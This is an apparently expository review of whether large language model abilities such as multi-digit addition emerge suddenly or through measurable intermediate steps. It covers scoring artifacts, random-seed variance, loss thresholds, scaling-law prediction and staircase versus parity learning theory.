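# Do large language model capabilities arrive through incremental intermediate features or all at once

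## What it means for a capability to arrive gradually or suddenly

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of it. It learns to translate, add numbers and write code during training, without anyone programming it to do so. Some of these abilities seem to appear abruptly. A model fails a task almost completely, and a somewhat later or larger version succeeds. Researchers disagree about what causes these jumps. The ability may consist of smaller pieces that the network learned earlier and that someone could have measured. Or the network may have had to find several pieces at once, in which case there was nothing to measure beforehand.

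A capability is a task that a model can do at a stated level of success under a stated way of asking. "The model gets 80% of three-digit sums right after seeing a few worked examples" is specific enough to check, but "the model can add" is not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also includes the sequence of models, the test questions and the scoring rule in the definition. Changing any of these can turn a smooth curve into an abrupt jump. Emergence means a sharp rise in a capability from near-chance performance.

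### How a language model learns

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts each token of a huge body of text from the tokens before it. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For one token, it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, suppose the text contains "457 + 368 = 825", with each digit as its own token. A model that has learned only that a digit comes next, and gives all ten digits equal probability, has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, on each digit of the answer. If the model instead gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, the loss on that digit is about 0.1.

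The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, often billions of them. For each weight, gradient descent computes whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss on the current batch of text. It then moves all the weights slightly in the directions that lower the loss, and repeats the process on the next batch. Most of the puzzle about sudden abilities comes from the fact that this method is local. It makes changes that lower the loss now, but the gradient doesn't favor a change that would help only in combination with three others, none of which exists yet.

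Almost everything known about when an ability arrives comes from checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can time a change. The Pythia models, a public family built for such studies, have 154 checkpoints each, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. A skill that grew steadily over 600 steps between two of those checkpoints would look instantaneous.

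A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, at each token position. A feature is a quantity that the network computes and that a researcher can read from the activations, such as whether the units column produced a carry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a feature should also influence what the model does. To produce the 2 in 825, the network has to combine the 5, the 6 and some trace of what happened in the units column, which are at different positions in the text. Attention heads bring this information together, and each head computes which earlier tokens to draw from. The network computes new activations for every input, using weights that change only during training.

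Language models go through other kinds of training after pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open family of models, divides training into base-model training and post-training. Base-model training includes pretraining and a "midtraining" stage, and the later stages use data that strengthens skills such as mathematics and code. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the post-training steps for OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the family. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference optimization then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

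### Training time and model size

Researchers can look for a jump by plotting one model's success against training time, using its checkpoints, or by plotting the success of finished models against their size, measured in weights. The best-known addition result compares models of different sizes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) recounts it: on three-digit sums, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. These figures don't show how success changed during training, so the largest model may have learned addition over most of its training run or in a small part of it. Even for the effect of size, there are only three data points, with a thirteenfold gap between the last two.

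People often confuse the two axes. *Emergence* (2025) quotes the influential 2022 definition by Wei and colleagues, which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their measure of scale includes computation, number of weights and amount of training data. Computation and data also grow as a single model trains, so the definition covers both comparisons between models and changes during one model's training.

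A capability can appear suddenly during training yet differ little between small and large models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a model benefits from having more text to look back on, by subtracting its loss at the 500th token of a passage from its loss at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 before a narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. After the window it was about 0.4, and it stayed there. It was also about 0.4 in models of many different sizes, except those with only one layer, which never acquired much of the ability.

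A milder case runs the other way. In *How2Everything* (2026), OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights take How2Bench, a benchmark built from how-to procedures. Over eight pretraining checkpoints the larger model's score climbed from 0.09 to 10.43, rising at every one. The smaller model never got past 1.6. Someone comparing only the finished pretrained models would find a large gap between sizes and would miss that the larger one had crossed it by degrees. (Both scores then rose steeply at midtraining, the larger model's to 22.29. That is a different matter again, because the training recipe had changed.)

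A toy calculation shows how progress over training time relates to progress with model size. Suppose a model with *N* weights takes time τ(*N*) to learn a skill, and its success after training time *t* depends only on the ratio of *t* to τ(*N*). Suppose also that τ is proportional to *N*^(−*k*), so larger models learn faster when *k* is positive. Then the slope of success against log *N* is *k* times its slope against log *t*. If *k* is zero, even a sudden jump during training does not show up when success is plotted against model size, which is roughly what Olsson and colleagues found. If *k* is 3, a gradual rise over log training time becomes three times as steep when plotted against log model size.

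In real models, learning time also depends on luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds (the numbers that fix a model's starting weights) at each size. On a simple repetition task, the skill arrived abruptly, at different points in training for different seeds, and on average earlier in larger models. Some of the small models never learned it, but every model at the two largest sizes did. Most comparisons have only one model per size, so a failure caused by an unlucky seed could be mistaken for a threshold in model size.

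### Three levels at which to look for a precursor

A precursor is something that a capability depends on and that can be measured before the capability appears. The dependence matters because many things, such as spelling, improve before a model can add, and most of them have nothing to do with arithmetic.

The schoolbook method of addition suggests which intermediate skills to look for. In 457 + 300, the last two digits of the answer can be copied from the first number. The problem 412 + 356 requires single-digit sums in every column, and 457 + 368 also requires carrying. A model that adds each column correctly but ignores carries would answer 715 instead of 825 to the last problem. If the digits are uniformly random, it would still get about a sixth of three-digit sums right, because each column has a 55% chance of producing no carry and all three must produce none (0.55³ ≈ 0.17).

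To look for steps in a model's behaviour, an observer sorts the test questions by what they require. If the skill came in steps, the model might first get right the questions that only require copying, then sums without carries, then sums with one carry, and finally sums like 555 + 445, where every column produces a carry. Its errors would also follow a pattern. If the skill came all at once, accuracy would stay at chance on every group, with no pattern in the errors, and then rise on all groups together. A score that counts only wholly correct answers can hide the steps, which is part of the dispute over jumps in capability between model sizes.

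Researchers can also look for intermediate features in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from the activations, such as whether the units column produced a carry. If the model learned in steps, the probe would start to succeed while the model's answers were still wrong, because the network could compute a carry before its later layers used it. If the capability arrived all at once, the probe would do no better than on an untrained network until the model's answers became correct.

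That comparison with an untrained network is essential because a carry is a simple function of two input digits, so a powerful enough probe can compute it by itself. It also helps to intervene on the network, which can show that the answer depends on the carry, something a probe alone cannot establish. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes such a test on trained models, in which switching only the deciding carry inside the network flipped exactly the answer digit that depended on it.

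Weights are the hardest level to interpret, and they can change a lot before anything else does. Suppose a skill's strength is the product of two weights, both starting at 0.01. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so early on both grow by a constant percentage, say 10% a step. After 24 steps each has grown about tenfold, but their product is still only 0.01. After another 24 the product is above 0.9. A plot of the output would show a long plateau and then a sudden rise, while a plot of the logarithm of either weight would show a straight line from the start.

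Gradient descent changes the weights a little at every step, even before a skill that arrives without warning. "No precursor in the weights" can therefore only mean that these changes look the same as those in a run that never acquires the skill. Telling the difference usually takes hindsight. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically work out the finished mechanism first and then search earlier checkpoints for its beginnings.

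Some measurements fall between the level of weights and the level of activations. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) tracked the share of a small network's attention that fell on positions relevant to its task, and found that it rose while the loss barely moved. Attention patterns depend on the input, so strictly they belong with the activations, but they reflect fairly directly how certain weights have changed.

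If a model can already do part of a task, something in its activations must produce that partial success, and something in its weights must produce those activations. The reverse does not hold, so a score that shows no partial success does not rule out precursors in the activations or weights. "No precursor in the score" is therefore a much weaker claim than "no precursor in the activations", which is weaker than "no precursor in the weights".

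### Learnable pieces, or several pieces at once

On one view, capabilities decompose into pieces that a network can learn separately, each of which lowers the loss. For example, a model with no information about the tens digit of a sum has a loss of 2.3 on that digit. If it can add the two digits in that column but has no information about the incoming carry, only two candidates remain, at odds of 55 to 45, and the loss drops to about 0.69. Tracking the carry removes the remaining loss. Gradient descent therefore favors each step in turn. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, explain addition through sub-tasks of this sort and expect the compound ones to come later because they rely on the simple ones. Learning theorists call a target with this structure a staircase.

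The opposing view is that for some capabilities, learning only some of the parts doesn't improve a model's predictions at all. Addition also contains a small example of this. If digits are uniformly random, knowing only one number's tens digit leaves all ten possible answers in that column equally likely, so a model needs both tens digits to do better than chance. The incoming carry helps only once the model has the column sum. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for sums of four numbers: no single input digit gives any information about any digit of the answer except the leading one. Finding two things at once is manageable, but the concern is with skills that require finding many. Theorists measure this by a target's leap, the number of new variables a learner must find together.

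To continue a repeated sequence, a language model can use an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. That head depends on another in an earlier layer, which passes each token's identity to the next position. Baherwani and colleagues found that their repetition task needed both heads. The earlier head could still be useful on its own, since knowing the previous token plausibly helps with ordinary prediction. If training builds it for some other reason, the model only has to learn the induction head to continue repeated sequences. Much of the disagreement is about whether the parts of a capability are useful before the whole is in place. That depends on the data. For example, partial skill improves prediction far more on real text, which is full of small and round numbers, than on uniformly random digits.

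The decomposition view gains support when a researcher identifies a part of a skill in advance, sees it appear before the whole skill in repeated runs, and finds that blocking it delays or prevents the rest. Identifying the part in advance matters because almost any finished skill can be divided into parts afterwards. The parts may also differ from the steps taught in school. Zhao and colleagues found that their small transformers learned the leading digit of a sum first, so an observer waiting for the units digit would have called the learning sudden. Scrambling the leading digit in the training data left accuracy on the lower digits near chance.

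The all-at-once view would gain support if measurements at all three levels stayed flat across finely spaced checkpoints, and if arrival times varied widely between seeds, as they would in a blind search. Measurements can also stay flat because they track the wrong thing, so a more informative test is to supply the pieces by hand. One piece alone should do nothing, and the full set should produce the skill. Baherwani and colleagues came close to this test when they took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had a skill and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. The skill largely appeared, and the effect was stronger when they patched more heads together. This fits the idea that the pieces work only jointly. It also means that the other components needed to turn the right attention patterns into a correct answer were already in place before the jump.

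## Jumps between model sizes and what causes them

Much of the dispute over jumps between model sizes stems from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They gathered dozens of published cases and plotted the scores of finished models against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For an emergent ability, scores stayed at the level of guessing as compute increased, then rose steeply. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models.

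One of their tasks was arithmetic, including three-digit sums like those described earlier. OpenAI's GPT-3 models began to succeed at 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Word in Context, which asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, was even harder. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when shown a single example, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion weights with no major change of architecture.

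Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds were not fixed properties of the abilities, and they were right. A LLaMA model with 13 billion weights soon beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, then got above chance on MMLU with only 1.5 billion weights, by training on 3 trillion tokens. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, taught sums of up to 35 digits to networks with fewer than 50 million weights, by a rough count. This shows that addition doesn't need 13 billion weights, but it is little evidence of when a general model will learn to add, because these networks trained only on addition, with the digits reversed and extra position hints.

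Even if the threshold moves, that does not explain why a score would stay at chance over a hundredfold increase in compute and then rise sharply.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the usual cause of these jumps is how researchers score answers. On a task whose answer is 30 tokens long, exact-match scoring gives credit only if all 30 are right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³⁰.

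| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

Suppose the four rows belong to four models of increasing size. The first two rarely get the whole answer right, while the last one usually does. But the models produce fewer wrong tokens with each increase in size, and the largest absolute drop is between the first two, where exact match barely changes.

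If the loss per token is ℓ = −ln *p*, the exact-match score for an answer of *L* tokens is e^(−*L*ℓ). This stays near zero until ℓ falls to around 1/*L*, where the score is 37%. Reaching that point requires getting about 72% of tokens right for a three-token answer and about 97% for a 30-token answer. Longer answers therefore seem to emerge at larger model sizes, even if the model is equally good at every token. If ℓ falls as a power of the number of weights, as scaling laws for the overall loss would suggest, a plot of exact match against the logarithm of model size looks much like the published jumps.

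Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, using products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size. Since the outputs were identical, only the scoring can account for the difference. However, the steady trend is based on four models, and the largest two, with 6.7 and 175 billion weights, differ in size by a factor of 26.

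The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model could get 90% of tokens right by answering nine questions in ten perfectly and getting every token of the tenth wrong. Its exact-match score would be 90%, but the formula gives 4%. In their arithmetic data, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, so the formula was a decent approximation there, but it may not be for tasks where one early mistake makes the rest of the answer wrong.

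Small test sets can make a model's low accuracy look like zero. A model with a true accuracy of 0.12% will score zero on a 100-question test about 88% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions and found that every GPT-3 model they tested, including the smallest, did better than chance.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) took this much further, sampling up to 100,000 answers to a single question. This makes tiny success rates measurable, so forecasters can fit a trend to models that would otherwise all score zero. Some abilities were still hard to predict. Models with 30 and 100 million weights never succeeded on the most difficult items, and some success rates grew faster with model size than the fitted law predicted. The paper proves that requiring several reasoning steps in a row makes success grow more slowly than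 the law predicts, which is the opposite of what one popular explanation for such fast growth assumes.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests that supplied many of the original examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, which gives full credit if the option the model rates most likely is correct and none otherwise. This figure is suggestive, but it would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics.

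Their screening measure can also miss large jumps. To flag possible jumps, it divides the total change in a score by the median step between neighboring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey with nearly the same title as Wei's, gives the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the measure is 8.5, below the cutoff for emergence, even though most people would call the 70-point step a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where it reports discontinuities that remain under a different scoring metric.

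### Multiple-choice tests and the wrong answers

Partial credit is an obvious remedy for exact match, but multiple choice has no equally good one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation, including ones that aren't among a question's listed options. To score a multiple-choice question, evaluators start with the log probability the model gives the correct option. They then discard everything except the listed options and rescale those options' probabilities to add up to one. Accuracy then measures only whether the correct option has the highest probability.

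For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute across models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. This held for only 40% of questions after the rescaling, and for even fewer with accuracy.

Most of the loss of predictability happens at the rescaling, because that step depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it is all on one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. To predict the score, a forecaster needs to know how the probability of each wrong option will change with scale, and these probabilities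 can differ by orders of magnitude even when the probability of the correct option is the same. The fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may change the result or have no effect.

This complicates the 2023 paper's recommendation to replace multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. Several of LaMDA's jumps on BIG-Bench disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the tasks this way. But the Brier score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options, and in the 2024 analysis it tracked compute no better than the rescaled probabilities did, so switching to a continuous score can remove a jump without making performance predictable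 from compute.

### Thresholds that survive a continuous score

Du and colleagues checked whether jumps persist when the score is continuous. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on a mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and ran each checkpoint on twelve tests. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss rather than model size. The three models fell on the same curve, so a small model trained long enough to reach a given loss did about as well as a large one that reached it sooner.

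On eight of the tests, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the math word problem set GSM8K. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on at most 500 billion tokens each. All of them, including a 6-billion-weight model trained on 250 billion tokens, stayed near chance on these four tests. The 1.5-billion-weight model, trained on 3 trillion tokens, passed the threshold. The jump on these tests therefore depends on loss, and it looks like an effect of model size when every model trains on a similar amount of text.

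To address the objection about scoring, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability stayed flat until the same loss threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they point out that it can improve while a model is still guessing. On a test where the four options are equally often correct, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. In their own models, the Brier score fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

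Du and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the 2023 rescoring of LaMDA. If the published Brier scores are averages over the options, as they think, then only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown. The smaller models would have improved smoothly because their guesses became better spread across the options.

This is good evidence that some starts are sharp for reasons other than scoring, but it has limits. Du and colleagues did not rescore the math word problems, where exact match follows a long written solution, so the objection that scoring causes the sharpness still applies to those. The value 2.2 is specific to their data and tokenizer and does not apply to other models. They also found that performance starts to improve suddenly but then climbs gradually, rather than going from incompetent to competent in one step.

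Zhao and colleagues suggest that scores on MMLU jump when a model learns how multiple-choice questions work. If that also explains the threshold, the threshold would be much less interesting. However, scores on RACE, a reading-comprehension test that Du and colleagues presented in a similar format, improved from the start in the same models. Du and colleagues think MMLU scores improved later because the test is harder, since its answers have to come from memory while those to RACE are in the passage. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

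### Whether a smooth score means a smooth skill

Even if partial credit turns a jump into a smooth curve, the skill itself may not have grown smoothly, because the partial credit may be for something else.

Loss and token edit distance could improve smoothly with model size even if the ability to carry in addition appeared at one particular size, because some of the improvement doesn't require carrying. For the first digit of the answer to 457 + 368, a model that assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8. Learning that a digit comes next reduces the loss to ln 10, or 2.3, so a model that can't add at all can achieve about four-fifths of the possible improvement. It might next learn that the sum of a number in the 400s and one in the 300s begins with 7 or 8, which also improves token edit distance and still doesn't require carrying.

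Multiple-choice tests provide evidence of this. Earlier researchers had found that the loss on correct BIG-Bench answers falls smoothly on nearly all tasks, and took this as a sign that the abilities grow smoothly. Du and colleagues reply that the loss on the *wrong* answers was falling at the same time, and that the two diverged only near the end of training. For most of training, the models were learning what an answer to such a question looks like. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues, the dispute is partly about what a score shows about mastery of the task, which the score's mathematical form can't settle.

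Averaging can mislead in the same direction. If a test mixes thirty kinds of question, and models learn each kind abruptly but at different sizes, the average will rise smoothly. (The total training loss may hide sudden changes in the same way.)

An average score can also stay flat while performance on some questions changes a lot. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected results from 56 models and sorted the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. Below the model size at which the overall score starts to rise sharply, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose with scale, while performance on the easiest questions rose and then fell. The two trends roughly canceled out, so the overall score stayed flat.

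One of their hard questions is which way heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models assigned an average probability of 0.18 to the correct option and 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the "not". A model that ignores the negation presumably processes more of the question correctly than one that guesses at random, but it scores lower. On this sort of test, a precursor of the full ability could therefore appear as a drop in the score.

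The grouping warrants some caution because Wu and Lo ranked difficulty by how well the smaller models did. A question those models got wrong by bad luck would land in the hard group and tend to show improvement in larger models even without a real gain in ability. The negation example doesn't depend on the grouping, and neither do their results with a version of the Brier score that ignores how probability is divided among the wrong options, which avoids part of Du's objection. Under that score, the curve for a Persian question-answering task became smooth, but those for MMLU and a multiple-choice arithmetic test still rose sharply.

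Sorting sums by whether they need a carry, as described earlier, would show which of these happened. If accuracy on the digit that the carry changes rises gradually with model size, the exact-match jump was an artifact. If it jumps too, the smooth token score was measuring something easier. Wei and colleagues had made the related point in 2022 that strict scoring of final answers doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should suddenly rise above chance.

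### Luck in training

Most of these curves have only one model at each size, so chance alone can produce a jump. Suppose that a model either acquires a skill and scores 90% or fails to and scores zero, and that the probability of acquiring it at four increasing sizes is 5%, 30%, 70% and 95%. Averaged over many training runs, the score would rise gradually, from 4.5% to 27%, 63% and 85.5%. With one run at each size, every score would be either zero or 90%. About 82% of such series would start at zero, jump once to 90% and stay there, and the size at which the jump occurred would vary between series.

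Zhao and colleagues (not the group that studied sums of four numbers) found this pattern in practice, in a paper first titled *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. They trained 200 networks at each size on addition, changing only the random seed. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, so to succeed a network had to have learned a method that extends to longer numbers. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

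As the networks got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of networks with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average accuracy within that group. In a similar experiment on counting, with 250 seeds per size, the researchers could pick one seed whose scores rose almost linearly with size and another whose scores jumped, even though both used the same data and settings.

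Exact-match scoring did not cause the split. The two groups remained under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in each answer. This is a stricter test than the average loss over tokens, because one bad token in a 40-digit sum barely changes the average.

They ran two further experiments on skills closer to ordinary language. In one, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The test used sentences where the rules disagree. Three-layer networks scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned to move the first auxiliary instead of the main one.

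The other experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of full-scale language models. Training such models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of the version with 0.5 billion weights. They randomized the last attention layer and the output layer differently in each copy, then trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

When 5% of the data was MMLU, most of the models scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing and means they weren't producing valid answers. At 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. The version with 1.5 billion weights already reached that level consistently at 10%. These models were recovering something they had known before, and much of the difference between the two groups was whether they answered in the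 right format, so the split is weak evidence that models acquire knowledge of law or physics by luck.

In the Qwen experiment, the models' loss on MMLU questions split into clusters, but the distribution of their overall training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. Two models can therefore have nearly the same training loss while only one of them has the skill. Du's common curve would then describe what usually happens at a given loss, and individual runs near a threshold could have the skill or lack it.

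In models trained from scratch on ordinary text, the evidence is mixed. Baherwani and colleagues, whose models learned a repetition task at unpredictable times across ten seeds, found that the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. The jump therefore wasn't an artifact of scoring only whether that token ranked first. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added extra seeds to the Pythia family, found that training was largely stable across seeds on standard tests, with some exceptions. The random seed probably matters a great deal for particular skills near the model size where they first become learnable, but not much for most benchmark averages.

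### How often the trend can be extended

Wei's second claim was about prediction, and researchers have since counted how often prediction works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier team's results on 46 tests and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance follows a simple, predictable trend as the loss falls. They sorted the other 28 into several groups. Some got worse with scale, some went up and down, and some were noisy or had no trend. Only one group showed the S-shaped rise that they call a breakthrough, so the 28 tests should not all be counted as jumps.

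Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of models on the same ten tests. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in one set but followed a clear trend in the other, where the test offered a different number of answer choices. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one set because the models' losses were too similar to reveal it. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one test, models trained on one body of web text looked better than those trained on another when loss was measured on web pages, but worse when it was measured on computer code.

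Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They trained 130 models at Apple, with up to 17 billion weights, using a consistent recipe. They found that −ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α, where *Q* is accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, *C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. This has the same shape as the exact-match formula above, with −ln *Q* in place of *L*ℓ. After fitting their formula to the smaller runs, they predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, and were off by about 2 percentage points on average.

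However, they fitted the curve using only runs that were at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their law therefore describes how a capability grows once a model visibly has some of it. It doesn't say when a model that is still guessing will stop guessing, which is the case Wei and colleagues had in mind. (Whether fine-tuning a small model can reveal a coming ability is a separate matter.)

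By 2026 there was some agreement that the choice of score can reduce the irregularity without removing it (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026; *Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026). *Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a 2025 result that strengthens Du's case by showing that pretraining loss correlates with capability even across different architectures and tokenizers, as long as the training data is the same. This nearly settles that model size itself is the wrong variable, but it doesn't explain why scores on some tests stay at chance until the loss has fallen by a certain amount.

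### Three kinds of jump

The clearest examples of jumps caused by the scoring method are GPT-3's on multi-digit arithmetic. Rescoring the same outputs removed them, and larger test sets showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero. Jumps on other tasks that grade long answers by exact match, including math word problems, should raise the same suspicion by default. LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps are less clear, because the smooth curve that replaced them may mostly reflect better-calibrated guessing. Scoring may not explain every jump in arithmetic either, since Wu and Lo still saw a sharp rise in multiple-choice arithmetic with a continuous score.

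Chance produces the jumps in adding and counting beyond the training length, in the question-formation task, and in repetition among the small Pythia models. In these cases a model really does either have the skill or lack it, and the odds of having it change gradually with size. It's unclear how many of the famous jumps belong in this group, because nobody has trained GPT-3 or PaLM dozens of times. PaLM's success at Word in Context, for instance, was seen in a single model with 540 billion weights.

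Some jumps remain after changing both the score and the seed. The best understood occur because smaller models lack the capacity for the task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, regardless of the scoring method. Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer networks never counted the longer sequences correctly, whatever their width or seed. On addition, successful networks first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. The start of the climb on MMLU and C-Eval also belongs with the remaining jumps for now, but its cause is unknown and nobody has repeated Du's large runs with many seeds.

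Capacity is only part of the explanation, even in the small networks. At the smallest sizes where any network learned addition, training still failed with most random seeds, so those networks had enough capacity for a solution that training usually didn't find. Making the networks larger kept raising the odds of finding it, well beyond the size that first had enough capacity.

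## The theory of staircase and leap functions

For one family of simple problems, theorists can work out which solutions gradient descent finds quickly or slowly, and why. The input is a list of *d* numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target, the answer the network should give, depends on only a few of these inputs. The network has to learn both which inputs matter and how they combine. We call the relevant inputs z₁, z₂ and so on, wherever they are in the list.

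### Targets as sums of monomials

Every such target is a weighted sum of monomials, which are products of some of the inputs. Two inputs give four possible cases and four monomials (1, z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂), so four coefficients can match any four answers. For example, a target that is 1 when both inputs are +1 and 0 otherwise equals ¼ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₂ + ¼z₁z₂. Three inputs give eight cases and eight monomials, and so on.

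A monomial's coefficient is the average, over all possible inputs, of the target times the monomial. It measures how well that monomial predicts the target by itself. Because the inputs are independent and fair, different monomials are uncorrelated. When the loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the target, learning a monomial therefore reduces the average loss by the square of its coefficient, regardless of which others the network has learned.

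Binary addition contains two contrasting targets, the outgoing carry and the written digit. Each column has three inputs, which are two digits and an incoming carry. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be these inputs, with the digit 0 encoded as +1 and the digit 1 as −1. The outgoing carry is the majority value of the three, ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂z₃). Each input alone helps to predict it, and copying any one of them gives the right carry 75% of the time. The written digit is z₁z₂z₃, and knowing only one or two of the inputs does not help to predict it. A target with only one monomial, like this one, is called a parity.

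### A staircase and a lone parity

Two possible target functions on 100 inputs are the parity z₁z₂z₃z₄ and the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. The staircase looks harder to learn because it contains the parity and three other terms.

Someone with a large pile of examples could find the staircase's relevant inputs by hand, sorting the pile by one input at a time. When z₁ is +1 the target averages +1, and when z₁ is −1 it averages −1. Sorting by any other input gives two equal averages, so z₁ stands out. Among the examples where z₁ is +1, the target is 1 + z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄, which averages 2 when z₂ is +1 and 0 when z₂ is −1. This effect of z₂ canceled out in the full pile because it has the opposite sign when z₁ is −1. Continuing like this finds all four inputs in at most 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 sorts.

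For the parity, sorting examples by any one, two or three inputs gives averages of zero, even if all of those inputs are correct. Only sorting by all four correct inputs together gives nonzero averages. There are 3,921,225 possible sets of four, and a set with three correct inputs gives the same zero averages as a set with none.

A greedy regression tree works in almost exactly this way, repeatedly splitting its data on whichever single input helps most. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) shows that the number of examples such trees need grows only with the logarithm of *d* for staircase-like targets, but exponentially with *d* for targets without that structure, so the contrast is not unique to neural networks.

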